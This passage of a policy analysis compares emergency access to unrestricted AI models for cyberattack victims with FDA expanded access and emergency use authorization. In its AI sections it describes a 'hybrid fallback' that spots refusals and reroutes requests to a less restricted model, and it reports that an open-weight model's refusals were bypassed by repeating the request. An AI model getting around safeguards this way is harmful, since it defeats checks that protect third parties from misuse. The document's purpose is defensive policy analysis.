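Partners may also be busy when victims need them most. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that some people called October 2026 "Black October" because of a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, and that the Wall Street Journal reported that cyber responders were strained. Lambert sees this as a sign of "the system working", since more people were patching the internet. That may be right for the internet as a whole, but a small hospital competing with banks for the same responders would probably end up with whichever firm was free, whether or not that firm had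 access.

Even if the hospital has capable analysts of its own, they cannot use the partner's model, so they must hand over the evidence and wait for the findings.

### Running a model of one's own

Hugging Face completed its analysis by switching to GLM 5.2 on its own servers. Cisco Talos argues that other defenders should prepare to do the same. It calls the aim "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation, not the AI provider, has the final say over what its AI may do. The organisation may still want safeguards, but it would set them itself. Cisco Talos describes four ways to achieve this.

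| Option | How it works | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private infrastructure | The organisation runs a model on its own chips or a private cloud | Full control over refusals | High upfront cost, scarce expertise, months of waiting for chips |
| Model-as-a-Service | A hosting company runs the model the organisation chooses | No hardware to buy or maintain | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared capacity may bring filters back |
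| Hybrid fallback | Software spots a refusal and sends the request to a second, less restricted model | Keeps the best commercial model for ordinary work | Two systems to maintain, which may interpret a request differently |
| Collective inference | An industry group funds and governs a shared model | Shares the cost among members | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once |

Only the largest organisations are likely to run the strongest models on private infrastructure. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. Smaller models need less memory but still need someone to maintain them.

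Renting computing power to run an open-weight model is a more serious alternative to emergency access. A victim with a cloud account and one person who knows how to use it might have a model working the same night, without an AI company's permission. It need not cost much. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. However, these prices are for the developers' own services, and a hospital could hardly send patient records to one without a suitable contract. It would need a trusted host with spare capacity.

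The best open-weight models are also Chinese, and some victims will refuse to use them or may not be allowed to. A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Running such a model on an isolated machine makes it harder for data to leak, but doesn't guarantee that the analysis is right.

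Open-weight models can also refuse requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, the work malware analysts do when they take a program apart to see how it works. Repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. Developers have also begun to hold back some abilities. Z.ai said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. But nobody can withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded, so a fallback that works in a drill should also work in an attack.

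Cisco Talos also advises security teams to measure how often their current model refuses. This is useful and takes little effort, but a refusal rate measured on everyday work may be far lower than the rate during an incident, because routine requests contain few real attack commands. Giving the model the evidence from an old incident would be a better test.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

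Open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability during the second half of 2026. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June, on 70 short tasks that included reverse engineering and finding vulnerabilities. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

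Later results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that by October GLM-5.3 scored as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model whose parameters came out in November with a closed model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks, though neither finished the hardest.

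A few months can matter a great deal. In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the original Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5, according to the agencies' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. The best US models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits.

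These tests measure attacking, not incident response. A model can be good at analysing logs without being able to break into Chrome. GLM 5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, even though CAISI rated it "still significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the closed models' remaining advantage is less in security knowledge than in keeping a long operation on course and adapting to setbacks, which a long investigation may also require.

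Emergency access also wouldn't necessarily unlock the newest model. OpenAI's lower tier keeps the ordinary safeguards on several of its latest models, so a responder in that tier might gain little over a good open-weight model. The gain would probably be larger at Anthropic, whose lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2. It should matter most to responders who need to write an exploit, because Kimi K3 did worst at that task and Moonshot deliberately made K3's successor weaker at it.

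The evaluations show that defenders who accept the restrictions get a capability advantage of several months, so Cisco Talos goes too far when it says that they increasingly get none. But a responder whose requests are blocked doesn't get this advantage, and is better off with an older model that answers them.

### Filters that recognise forensic work

Better filters would require nothing from the victim, so they could help even a small organisation that had made no preparations and had not known it would need to join a programme. One way to design them is to rate a request by what the answer would contribute to an attack, as Linder and colleagues propose.

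Even a good filter could interrupt an investigation, because an investigation involves many requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of forensic requests and a team sends 500, the team should expect five blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of having no blocks is less than 1%. Five blocks would be a nuisance, but the responders could work around them.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Requests in one investigation contain the same malicious program and attack commands, so a filter that reacts to one request will probably react to many. A filter with a low average error rate could therefore leave 99 victims undisturbed and block almost every request from the hundredth. AI companies don't appear to publish how many investigations their filters disrupt, which is the useful measure for incident responders, rather than how many requests are blocked.

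AI companies also have reason to err towards blocking. A company may face lawsuits and headlines if its filter lets through a request that leads to an attack on a hospital, but it may never learn that the filter blocked the hospital's analyst. Reporting blocked investigations separately would at least make such mistaken blocks visible.

Developers could instead try to remove the dangerous skill from the model, so that filters have less to catch. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, so it kept plenty of attacking ability.

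No filter based on content could cover everything a responder needs. A filter that blocks a request for a new exploit is working as intended, even if the exploit is meant to test a fix. The company can allow that request only if it knows who is asking.

### Who would still need an exception?

Emergency access would help some small victims that no AI company has vetted, but fewer than one might expect. A clinic with nobody who can investigate an intrusion would gain little from an unrestricted model and needs a response firm instead. A clinic with a capable IT worker could gain a lot, particularly if it has no approved firm on contract and can't arrange an open-weight model the same night. But the AI company would know almost nothing about such a clinic, so the clinic's request would be among the hardest to check.

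Responders hired during an attack have a stronger claim. They have the skill to use the model immediately but lack approval, which at Anthropic could take about nine days for a firm starting from scratch. Advance approval would solve this for firms that do incident response all year, and they have little excuse for not applying. It would not help a local IT contractor who takes the job because every specialist is busy.

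Approved users who need a higher tier are the easiest to check, since the provider already has their identity, account history and security arrangements on record. A hospital with Anthropic's Defense Access, for example, might need to develop an exploit to confirm that a patch works, but would have to wait two weeks or more for the next tier. This need is often less urgent, because teams confirm patches late in the response and can usually take other precautions. It becomes urgent when the hospital has switched off a system that patients depend on and won't restart it until someone shows that the patch works.

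## How can one patient get an unapproved drug within hours?

A doctor in the United States can get an unapproved drug for a dying patient within hours by calling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the manufacturer has agreed to supply it. The FDA decides before the first dose but accepts most of the paperwork afterwards. It allows about 99% of the requests it receives. That rate doesn't measure how often patients get the drugs their doctors want, because manufacturers can refuse first, and little is known about how often they do.

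### Who qualifies

This route, expanded access, differs from a clinical trial in its main aim, which is to treat, diagnose or monitor a patient rather than to learn whether the drug is safe and works. The current rules took effect in October 2009 and form subpart I of part 312 in title 21 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. For any request, the FDA must find that:

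- the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease
- no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists
- the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease
- supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval, or otherwise hold back its development

"Immediately life-threatening" includes any stage of disease at which death is reasonably likely within months, or at which premature death is likely without early treatment. A "serious" disease has a substantial effect on daily life, which usually excludes short illnesses that clear up by themselves.

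The condition about trials protects future patients. If sick people could easily get a drug outside a trial, fewer would join one and risk getting a placebo, and it would take longer to find out whether the drug works. The FDA therefore generally expects patients to join a trial if they can. According to the FDA's guidance for companies and doctors, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), even a series of single-patient requests could affect a drug's development when the disease is rare.

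For a single-patient request, the doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous to the patient than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient can't get the drug through a trial or an existing access programme.

The FDA wants more evidence when more people will take the drug. For an intermediate-size group, which can run from two patients to hundreds, it wants enough safety data to justify a trial of about that size and at least an early sign that the drug could work. For widespread use, the manufacturer must also be seeking approval and have trials finished or under way. If the disease is serious but not immediately life-threatening, the evidence normally comes from late-stage trials. Patients often get widespread access after the trials end and before the drug goes on sale.

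A new application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency clears or blocks it sooner. The emergency telephone procedure is available only for single-patient requests. Emergency use authorization, which can cover a whole population, is a separate power.

### An emergency request, step by step

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, a doctor has a patient with a severe viral infection that approved drugs have failed to control. This is a fairly typical emergency. The FDA's antiviral division handled 911 of the 2,122 emergency requests that the agency's drug centre reviewed in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, according to *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

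The doctor first has to decide whether the case is urgent enough. The FDA reserves the emergency procedure for patients who need treatment within "a very limited number of hours" or before the next business day. Long-term treatment to slow a disease generally doesn't qualify, even if the disease is grave.

Next, the doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug. The FDA cannot compel a company to supply it, even after authorising the treatment, so the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, puts the company's review first in its outline of the process. Companies developing drugs for serious diseases must publish a contact address, a procedure, their general criteria and how soon they expect to acknowledge a request. They don't have to publish a deadline for deciding, and a company with nobody on call could take all night to respond.

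A company that agrees to provide the drug normally gives the doctor a letter of authorization. The letter lets the FDA consult the file the company submitted before testing the drug on people, which describes how the company makes the drug and what it knows about toxicity. A hospital doctor could hardly supply that information. The letter can reach the FDA later, with the rest of the paperwork.

The doctor then calls the FDA, which has an emergency call centre for nights and weekends. An internal FDA policy directs the drug centre to review emergency requests as soon as they arrive. It also warns that staff may be slow to respond to faxes sent after hours, so phoning is safer.

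During the call, the doctor must explain how the case meets each condition and promise to send a written application. Treatment can begin at once if the FDA's reviewer agrees, but if the reviewer thinks the patient qualifies and can wait, the doctor has to apply in the ordinary way. The reviewer may also refuse without being able to give the full reason, because the decision may rest on confidential company files that the doctor can't see.

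Before the first dose, the doctor must still get informed consent from the patient or a legal representative, with a few exceptions. But the doctor does not have to wait for approval from the hospital's institutional review board, the ethics board that protects people in medical research. According to the FDA's *Emergency IND Timeline* and its guidance, the main remaining duties come after treatment starts.

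| When | What the doctor must do |
|---|---|
| Within 5 working days of treatment | Notify the ethics board |
| Within 15 working days of the FDA's authorization | Send the FDA the written application |
| Within 7 calendar days | Report any unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening and that the drug may have caused |
| Within 15 calendar days of finding that a reaction qualifies | Report other serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused |
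| When treatment ends | Send the FDA a written summary of the results, including any adverse effects |

The emergency procedure postpones the written case and the ethics review, but still requires the FDA's decision, the manufacturer's agreement and the patient's consent before treatment.

The FDA can decide by telephone largely because others have already done much of the checking. The manufacturer has tested the drug and filed the results, and a state has licensed the doctor. Most of the new facts concern the patient, and a doctor can describe those in one call. An AI company contacted by an unknown clinic under attack has much less information to rely on, because incident responders have no general licence to look up.

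Several rules stop hospitals from using the emergency route as a normal source of supply. An authorization generally covers a single course of treatment for a set period, and each additional patient needs a separate request. Once a hospital has used a drug in an emergency, its ethics board should review any later use in advance, although the FDA does not intend to refuse a second emergency request just because there was no time for that review. If the agency receives many similar requests, it can ask the manufacturer to set up a group programme. A doctor who submits a request takes on the legal duties of both the sponsor and the investigator of a study, including keeping records, so one named person is responsible for the treatment.

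### The shorter form

Until June 2016, a doctor who wanted an unapproved drug for one patient had to fill in the same form that manufacturers use to start a clinical trial. The FDA then introduced a simpler alternative, Form 3926, which has 11 items instead of 26 and takes an estimated 45 minutes on average to complete. The doctor gives the patient's history, the reason for using the drug, the dose and duration, and a monitoring plan. The manufacturer's letter covers most of the technical evidence.

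For ordinary requests, the doctor can also tick a box on the form to ask that the ethics board's chair or another designated member approve the treatment without a full board meeting.

In an emergency, the doctor completes the form after treatment has begun, so the shorter form saves work but doesn't bring the first dose forward. The 45 minutes also excludes everything outside the FDA's process. *Taking AIM at serious illness* (Joly, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes a service at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that helps doctors with these requests. It lists communication with the manufacturer among the time-consuming parts, along with the hospital's requirements for contracts, ethics review, pharmacy and billing. In 2017, GAO heard that some ethics boards still required the longer form.

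### How fast and how often the FDA agrees

*Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2* (Jarow, Lemery, Bugin and colleagues, 2017) is the longest review of FDA decisions. It covers almost 9,000 requests to the agency's drug centre over ten years, of which the FDA allowed 99.3%. The FDA turned down 62, including 38 emergency requests. It most often refused those 38 because the patient was stable on existing treatment or the case wasn't an emergency.

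GAO examined four years of requests to the FDA's drug centre and its biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. The FDA allowed 5,697 of 5,753 requests (99.0%), including 2,436 of the 2,451 emergency requests.

GAO found that the median response to an emergency application took less than a day. FDA officials said they try to answer within hours. The slowest approval took 15 days at the drug centre and 25 at the biologics centre. These times cover only the FDA's review, not any time the doctor spent persuading the manufacturer. For non-emergency single-patient applications that the FDA allowed, the median was 3 days at the drug centre and 19 at the biologics centre.

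More recent figures cover approvals but not waiting times. The drug centre allowed 423 of 425 emergency applications in fiscal 2019, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access Submission Receipts Report* for that year. In fiscal 2020, when the pandemic began, it allowed 1,776 of 1,779. Emergency applications to the biologics centre rose from 141 to 6,292 in a year, and it allowed all but seven, according to the FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports*. The agency kept allowing nearly all applications as their number rose, but it is unknown whether it still answered within hours or looked as closely at each case.

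The biologics centre's record has been less consistent since then. In fiscal 2022 it refused 18 of 283 emergency applications, more than the 15 refusals GAO had counted across both centres over four years. The following year it allowed all 136 emergency applications, but only 94% of expanded access requests overall.

The FDA sometimes refuses many requests. In fiscal 2018 its biologics centre allowed only 52 of 123 ordinary single-patient applications. It had received many requests for the same product, and found either that the risks were unreasonable or that it had too little information to judge, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive*. Without that product, the approval rate would have been 91%.

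### What does a 99% approval rate show?

The FDA would have a similar approval record whether it received only good requests or approved everything without reading it. There is some evidence that it does review the requests. In a random sample of 150 ordinary single-patient requests that the agency had allowed, Jarow and colleagues found that it had recommended changes to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent process in 11%. So the review improved some of the treatments it allowed. The sample excluded emergency requests, however, and a reviewer on a late-night call has less time to suggest improvements.

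Most of the filtering probably happens before a request reaches the FDA, because doctors decide which patients to apply for and manufacturers decide which applications can go ahead. GAO asked nine manufacturers, too few to represent the industry, how they choose. They considered the patient's condition and whether the patient could join a trial, but also whether they had enough of the drug, what the request would cost them and whether a refusal would bring bad publicity.

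Some manufacturers also worried that a patient's bad reaction would count against the drug when they sought approval. This fear seems exaggerated. GAO cites a review of ten years of records that found only two cases where reactions under expanded access contributed to the FDA halting a drug's trials. But a manufacturer can refuse without justifying its fears. Even Right to Try laws, which are meant to make access easier, don't require companies to supply a drug.

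Janssen's figures show how much this filtering can matter. The company, part of Johnson & Johnson, asked a committee of medical experts, ethicists and patient representatives at New York University to judge anonymised requests for a cancer drug. In the second half of 2015, the committee recommended approving 60 of 76 requests, and Janssen approved all 60. If the FDA then allowed 99% of those, about 78% of the original requests would have succeeded, but the FDA's statistics would still have shown 99%. Other manufacturers may be much stricter or more generous. The committee also met weekly, which would be too slow for the patient on Saturday morning.

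Some patients never ask a manufacturer for access. *Expanded Access INDs*, an article in the drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that critics think barriers keep "vast numbers" of patients from making a request. That is plausible, since a doctor has to know that the route exists and find time to use it, but nobody seems to have counted these patients.

Approval rates also can't show whether the drugs helped. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* looked at 398 programmes in the US trials registry and found that only 2% had reported results there. The FDA had approved 76% of the 210 experimental drugs involved. By comparison, a study that GAO cites found that 9.6% of drugs entering human trials eventually win approval. The difference is probably due to timing, because manufacturers told GAO they are more willing to share a drug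 late in its development, when they know more about it.

An AI company that approved 99% of emergency requests would be taking a different kind of risk from the FDA. Requests to the FDA come from licensed doctors, and the manufacturer has usually already accepted them, whereas an AI company would have to do both the manufacturer's screening and the FDA's review. A drug the FDA wrongly allows is most likely to harm the patient, who had little to lose and normally consented, while an attacker wrongly given access to an AI company's model would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

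### The baby who got his own drug

In 2025, doctors used single-patient expanded access to give an infant, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment made only for him. He was born with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disease that affects about one person in 1.3 million, according to *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine*. People with the disease lack a working enzyme needed to dispose of ammonia, a waste product of protein. The treatment was a base editor, a molecular tool that changes a single letter of DNA, delivered in tiny fat particles to correct his mutation.

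His case fits the FDA's conditions well. When the disease appears in newborns, it kills an estimated 50% of them in early infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. Alternatives included a low-protein diet, drugs that remove ammonia, dialysis and eventually a liver transplant. But they are burdensome and protect patients only partly, so the FDA could reasonably consider them unsatisfactory. The risks were harder to judge because nobody had received this treatment before, though the team had tested its safety in mice and primates, as *Two Classes of Protein Therapeutics* describes. A drug designed for one child's mutation was also unlikely to draw patients away from a trial.

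The FDA reportedly cleared the application in about a week, much faster than the standard 30 days but much slower than an emergency telephone call. According to *CRISPR Technology*, the team designed and manufactured the treatment within six months of KJ's birth, and he received two doses, at about seven and eight months old. The FDA's review therefore took only about one of the roughly thirty weeks before his first dose.

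After treatment, KJ could eat more protein, needed less medication, and got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. Almendro and Kassim (2025), who both work for the life sciences company Danaher, conclude in *Making the impossible possible* that personalised gene editing can be "safely and effectively deployed" in urgent, life-threatening conditions. That conclusion goes too far for early results from one child with no comparison patient. KJ's case does show that the FDA can review an entirely new treatment quickly when the safety tests are ready. A faster review would have made little difference in his first weeks of life, because the drug did not yet exist.

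## How does the US authorise unapproved medical products in a public emergency?

In a public emergency, the FDA can let doctors, laboratories and the public use an unapproved medical product without a separate request for each patient. Before it can grant this emergency use authorization (EUA), a senior official must find that there is an emergency or a serious threat, and the health secretary must declare that the circumstances justify EUAs. The FDA then judges each product by a lower standard than for full approval. In 2020 it authorised Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine three weeks after the company applied. But earlier that year the system delayed coronavirus tests, because laboratories that normally make their own tests without the FDA's permission now needed it.

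### From a threat to an authorization

The US authorises unapproved medical products in an emergency under section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code). The section first covered military emergencies, and the Project BioShield Act extended it to domestic and public health emergencies in 2004.

The process starts with a formal finding by a member of the cabinet. There are four kinds:

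- The homeland security secretary finds a domestic emergency with a heightened risk of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack.
- The defence secretary finds a military emergency with a heightened risk of such an attack on US forces, or of an attack by other means that threaten their lives.
- The health secretary finds a public health emergency that affects national security or the health and security of Americans living abroad.
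- The homeland security secretary identifies a particular agent, such as a germ or a poison, as a "material threat" to national security or to those Americans.

Officials can act before people fall ill, because a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. In August 2025, for example, the health secretary determined that the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, had a significant potential to cause one, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page.

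Next, the health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product. The screwworm declaration covers only animal drugs. For COVID-19, the secretary made four declarations between 4 February and 27 March 2020. The first covered tests, and the last covered drugs and biological products, which include vaccines.

A declaration allows the FDA to consider products one at a time, but does not itself put any into use. The FDA must publish each authorization with its reasons.

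These steps can take a day or many weeks. On 9 August 2022, the health secretary made both the finding and the declaration for mpox vaccines, and the FDA authorised emergency use of the vaccine Jynneos the same day. It already knew the product, which it had approved for adults in 2019. After a military finding, the law gives the health secretary 45 days to decide whether a declaration is appropriate. The Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title) made a finding on 15 July 2026 that concerned pain drugs for battlefield casualties. The health secretary's declaration followed 47 days later, on 31 August, according to the Department of Health and Human Services notice *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026). The FDA still had to decide on each drug.

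### How much evidence does the FDA need?

To authorise a product, the FDA must conclude that:

- the agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease
- it is reasonable to believe, from all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease
- it is reasonable to believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks
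- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists

Full approval of a drug requires "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means well-controlled clinical trials. For an emergency authorization, the FDA must consider such trials only "if available". The standard is also lower for medical devices, which include diagnostic tests. An emergency authorization requires a "reasonable belief" that a test may be effective, rather than the "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" that the FDA normally wants, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General.

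Emergency authorization also requires less paperwork. A manufacturer sends the FDA 100 to 200 pages to seek emergency authorization for a test, compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022).

The FDA can ask for more than the minimum standard of "may be effective". It recommended that laboratory tests for the coronavirus's genetic material detect at least 95% of infections and give negative results for at least 98% of uninfected people. Even a test that accurate produces many false positives when few people are infected. If 10 people in a group of 1,000 have the virus, the test will find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the others.

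The FDA also accepted weaker evidence of accuracy. Samples from infected patients were scarce in early 2020, so the FDA let developers check their tests on "contrived" samples, which are human specimens with virus material added. These are less reliable than patient samples. The FDA authorised 59 tests on this basis, and one of its officials told the inspector general's staff that the smaller set of samples it required was "a low bar".

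The condition about alternatives would transfer easily to AI. A hospital already running a suitable open-weight model has a weaker claim to emergency access than one that has none. But the alternative must be "available", and a model that would take the hospital a week to set up is no use during an attack.

Unlike expanded access, use under an emergency authorisation isn't legally treated as a clinical trial, so doctors don't need an ethics board's approval and don't have to apply to the FDA for each patient. In both cases, nobody has to supply the product.

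Section 564 leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court. That helps the FDA act quickly but weakens a check on bad decisions. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) write that during the pandemic the Trump administration put political pressure on public health officials, including at the FDA. An official under such pressure can more easily defend a doubtful authorization when the legal standard is only that a product may work.

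### What the FDA can require, and how an authorization ends

The FDA attaches conditions to every authorization of an unapproved product. As far as the emergency permits, it must make sure health workers know that the product has only emergency authorization, and know its benefits and risks, how much remains unknown, and the alternatives. Patients must get the same information and be told that they may refuse the product. The FDA must also arrange for people to report harmful effects and for manufacturers to keep records that it can inspect.

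Other conditions are optional. The FDA can limit who distributes the product, who gives it to patients, which patients may have it and in what circumstances. It can restrict advertising and require manufacturers to collect data on how well the product works. It can also relax some ordinary rules, including those on manufacturing.

For coronavirus tests, the conditions included fact sheets for health workers and required developers to report suspected false results. Developers also had to ask the FDA before changing their tests. By the end of 2021, the FDA had received more than 18,000 reports of problems with authorised and unauthorised COVID-19 tests.

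An authorization lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration behind it or the FDA revokes it. The FDA must review authorizations periodically, and it can revise or revoke one if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the legal test, or if doing so would protect public health or safety. In June 2020 it revoked its authorization for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, less than three months after granting it.

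The law requires the health secretary to announce the end of a declaration far enough ahead for manufacturers to dispose of unapproved products or take them back. It also lets patients who have already started a treatment continue it after the declaration ends, for as long as their doctor finds necessary.

The law also creates some pressure to replace authorizations with full approvals. Once an authorization has lasted more than a year, the health secretary must tell the company in writing what obstacles to approval remain and what each side will do about them. But the law sets no deadline for removing those obstacles.

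### Three weeks for a vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorisation of their coronavirus vaccine on 20 November 2020. The FDA granted it 21 days later, on 11 December, and authorised Moderna's vaccine a week after that, according to the FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025).

Those three weeks cover only the final step. The health secretary had declared in March, almost eight months before they began, that circumstances justified authorizing drugs and biological products. Pfizer and BioNTech had also tested the vaccine in a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers. The FDA therefore had far more evidence than the "may be effective" standard requires, and it could spend the three weeks studying the results.

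The FDA had good reason to spend longer reviewing the vaccine than it spends on an emergency request for one patient, because a mistake about the vaccine could have harmed millions of healthy people.

Three weeks would be much too long during a cyberattack. The intruder at Hugging Face was active for only four and a half days. An AI company would therefore have to assess in advance what its model can do and what emergency help would be acceptable, so that during an attack it only had to decide whether to approve the applicant.

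### The tests that had to wait

A manufacturer can make a diagnostic test as a kit and sell it to many laboratories, or a single laboratory, such as one in a hospital, can design and make a test for its own use. The FDA has long held that it can regulate both kinds, but it has mostly chosen not to enforce its rules on laboratory-made tests. Hospitals therefore use many such tests that the FDA has never reviewed.

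In a declared emergency, the FDA has usually expected laboratories to get its authorization before using tests they make themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *HHS Announcement on FDA Premarket Review of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2020) explains that this is an extra requirement for laboratories, whose tests would normally get no review, whereas emergency authorization lets manufacturers of test kits avoid the full review. The FDA's legal position was also open to dispute. Evans and Clayton (2020), in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, call its power over laboratories in emergencies an "asserted authority".

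On 4 February 2020, the health secretary declared that circumstances justified emergency authorisations for coronavirus tests. The same day, the FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. But the test soon failed in many of the laboratories that received it. By 10 February, ten state and local public health laboratories had reported problems with one component, and by 12 February, 26 had. An FDA official later concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault.

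The CDC's test was the only one authorized until 29 February. The FDA had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using it, and began to doubt this only because of news reports. When the FDA asked on 21 February, the CDC replied that seven were. The FDA had been slow to notice because it dealt directly with test developers, not with the laboratories that used the tests.

Three days later, the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA asking it to let some of its members use tests they had developed. The FDA learned from this and other letters that many laboratories hadn't known they could apply for authorization.

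On 29 February, the FDA changed its policy to let a laboratory certified for complex testing use its own test before authorization, once it had checked the test's accuracy and notified the FDA. The laboratory then had 15 business days to apply for authorization. Seven laboratories had notified the FDA within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, two of the country's largest laboratory companies, began testing in early March (Sarata, 2021, *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19*).

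### How much of the delay came from the rule?

The FDA's defence is that it had almost no tests to approve. It told GAO that until the end of February only the CDC had sent it data from testing patient samples. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers that had tried to get material to check their tests found it at least somewhat challenging. Most developers had little access to such material until the middle or end of March.

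This defence is only partly convincing. Laboratories that didn't know they could apply would not have sent in data, and others may have thought applying wasn't worth the work while the CDC's test was supposed to meet the country's needs. The laboratories that started within days of the policy change were probably close to ready beforehand.

But laboratories clearly faced obstacles other than permission. Thousands had the right certificate, so if permission had been the only obstacle, more than seven would surely have come forward in the first week. The rule probably delayed some laboratories by days or weeks in February, but the contamination and the shortage of samples would have limited testing under any rule. Nobody can say how many more people laboratories would have tested without the rule.

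The case still shows that declaring an emergency can impose restrictions as well as lift them. The declaration let the FDA authorise the CDC's test in a day, but it also meant that a hospital laboratory needed permission for a kind of work it normally did without it. Because the FDA had authorised only one test, a single manufacturing fault left most public health laboratories with no test to use.

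An AI company could make a similar mistake if it created an emergency route and then required it for all work on live attacks. On the day of an attack, a victim could then lose even the help that ordinary accounts get, such as sorting security alerts. An emergency grant should only add to what an ordinary account allows.

### Letting tests in before review

After February 2020, the FDA became too lenient. In March, it extended its looser rules to manufacturers' kits and to antibody tests, many of which turned out to be poor. By the end of September 2021, it had authorised 412 tests and was letting developers offer another 370 whose applications it had not yet reviewed.

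The health department made this harder to manage in August 2020, when it announced that the FDA could not require authorization for laboratory-made tests without formal rule-making. The FDA responded in October by declining to review such tests, and the department then ordered it to review any that laboratories submitted voluntarily. The department reversed its August 2020 policy in November 2021, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2021).

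FDA officials told GAO that the risks of the unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits as their number grew. Yet the agency did not start phasing out its leniency until that same month. It also had no policy on when to begin or end such leniency in a future emergency, and GAO recommended that it write one.

The FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lists what the agency intends to consider before allowing unauthorised tests: how urgently the country needs them, their benefits and risks, whether authorised tests could meet the need, and what could reduce the harm from false results. The agency may set an initial period for allowing the tests, and intends to stop allowing them when, for example, authorised tests can meet demand. The guidance is sensible but not binding, and it doesn't specify a number of tests or days that would trigger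 a decision.

In a separate draft policy, the FDA proposed letting certain laboratories offer urgently needed tests while no relevant emergency declaration was in force, if they had checked the tests and told the agency. Unless the FDA issued another policy at the same time, laboratories could lose this leniency when the health secretary declared an emergency, which would recreate the problem of February 2020.

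### Authorizations that outlast the emergency

The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 expired on 11 May 2023, but the emergency authorizations continued because they depend on declarations under section 564, which are legally separate. Medtech Insight's *COVID-19 EUAs To Stay Active After Public Health Emergency Ends* reported that the health secretary had confirmed this in a March 2023 notice.

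The FDA has since revoked some authorizations individually. In August 2025, it revoked the one for Actemra, an immune drug, because the same drug now had an approved use that was an adequate alternative, according to PolicyRisk's *EUA for Actemra Revoked*.

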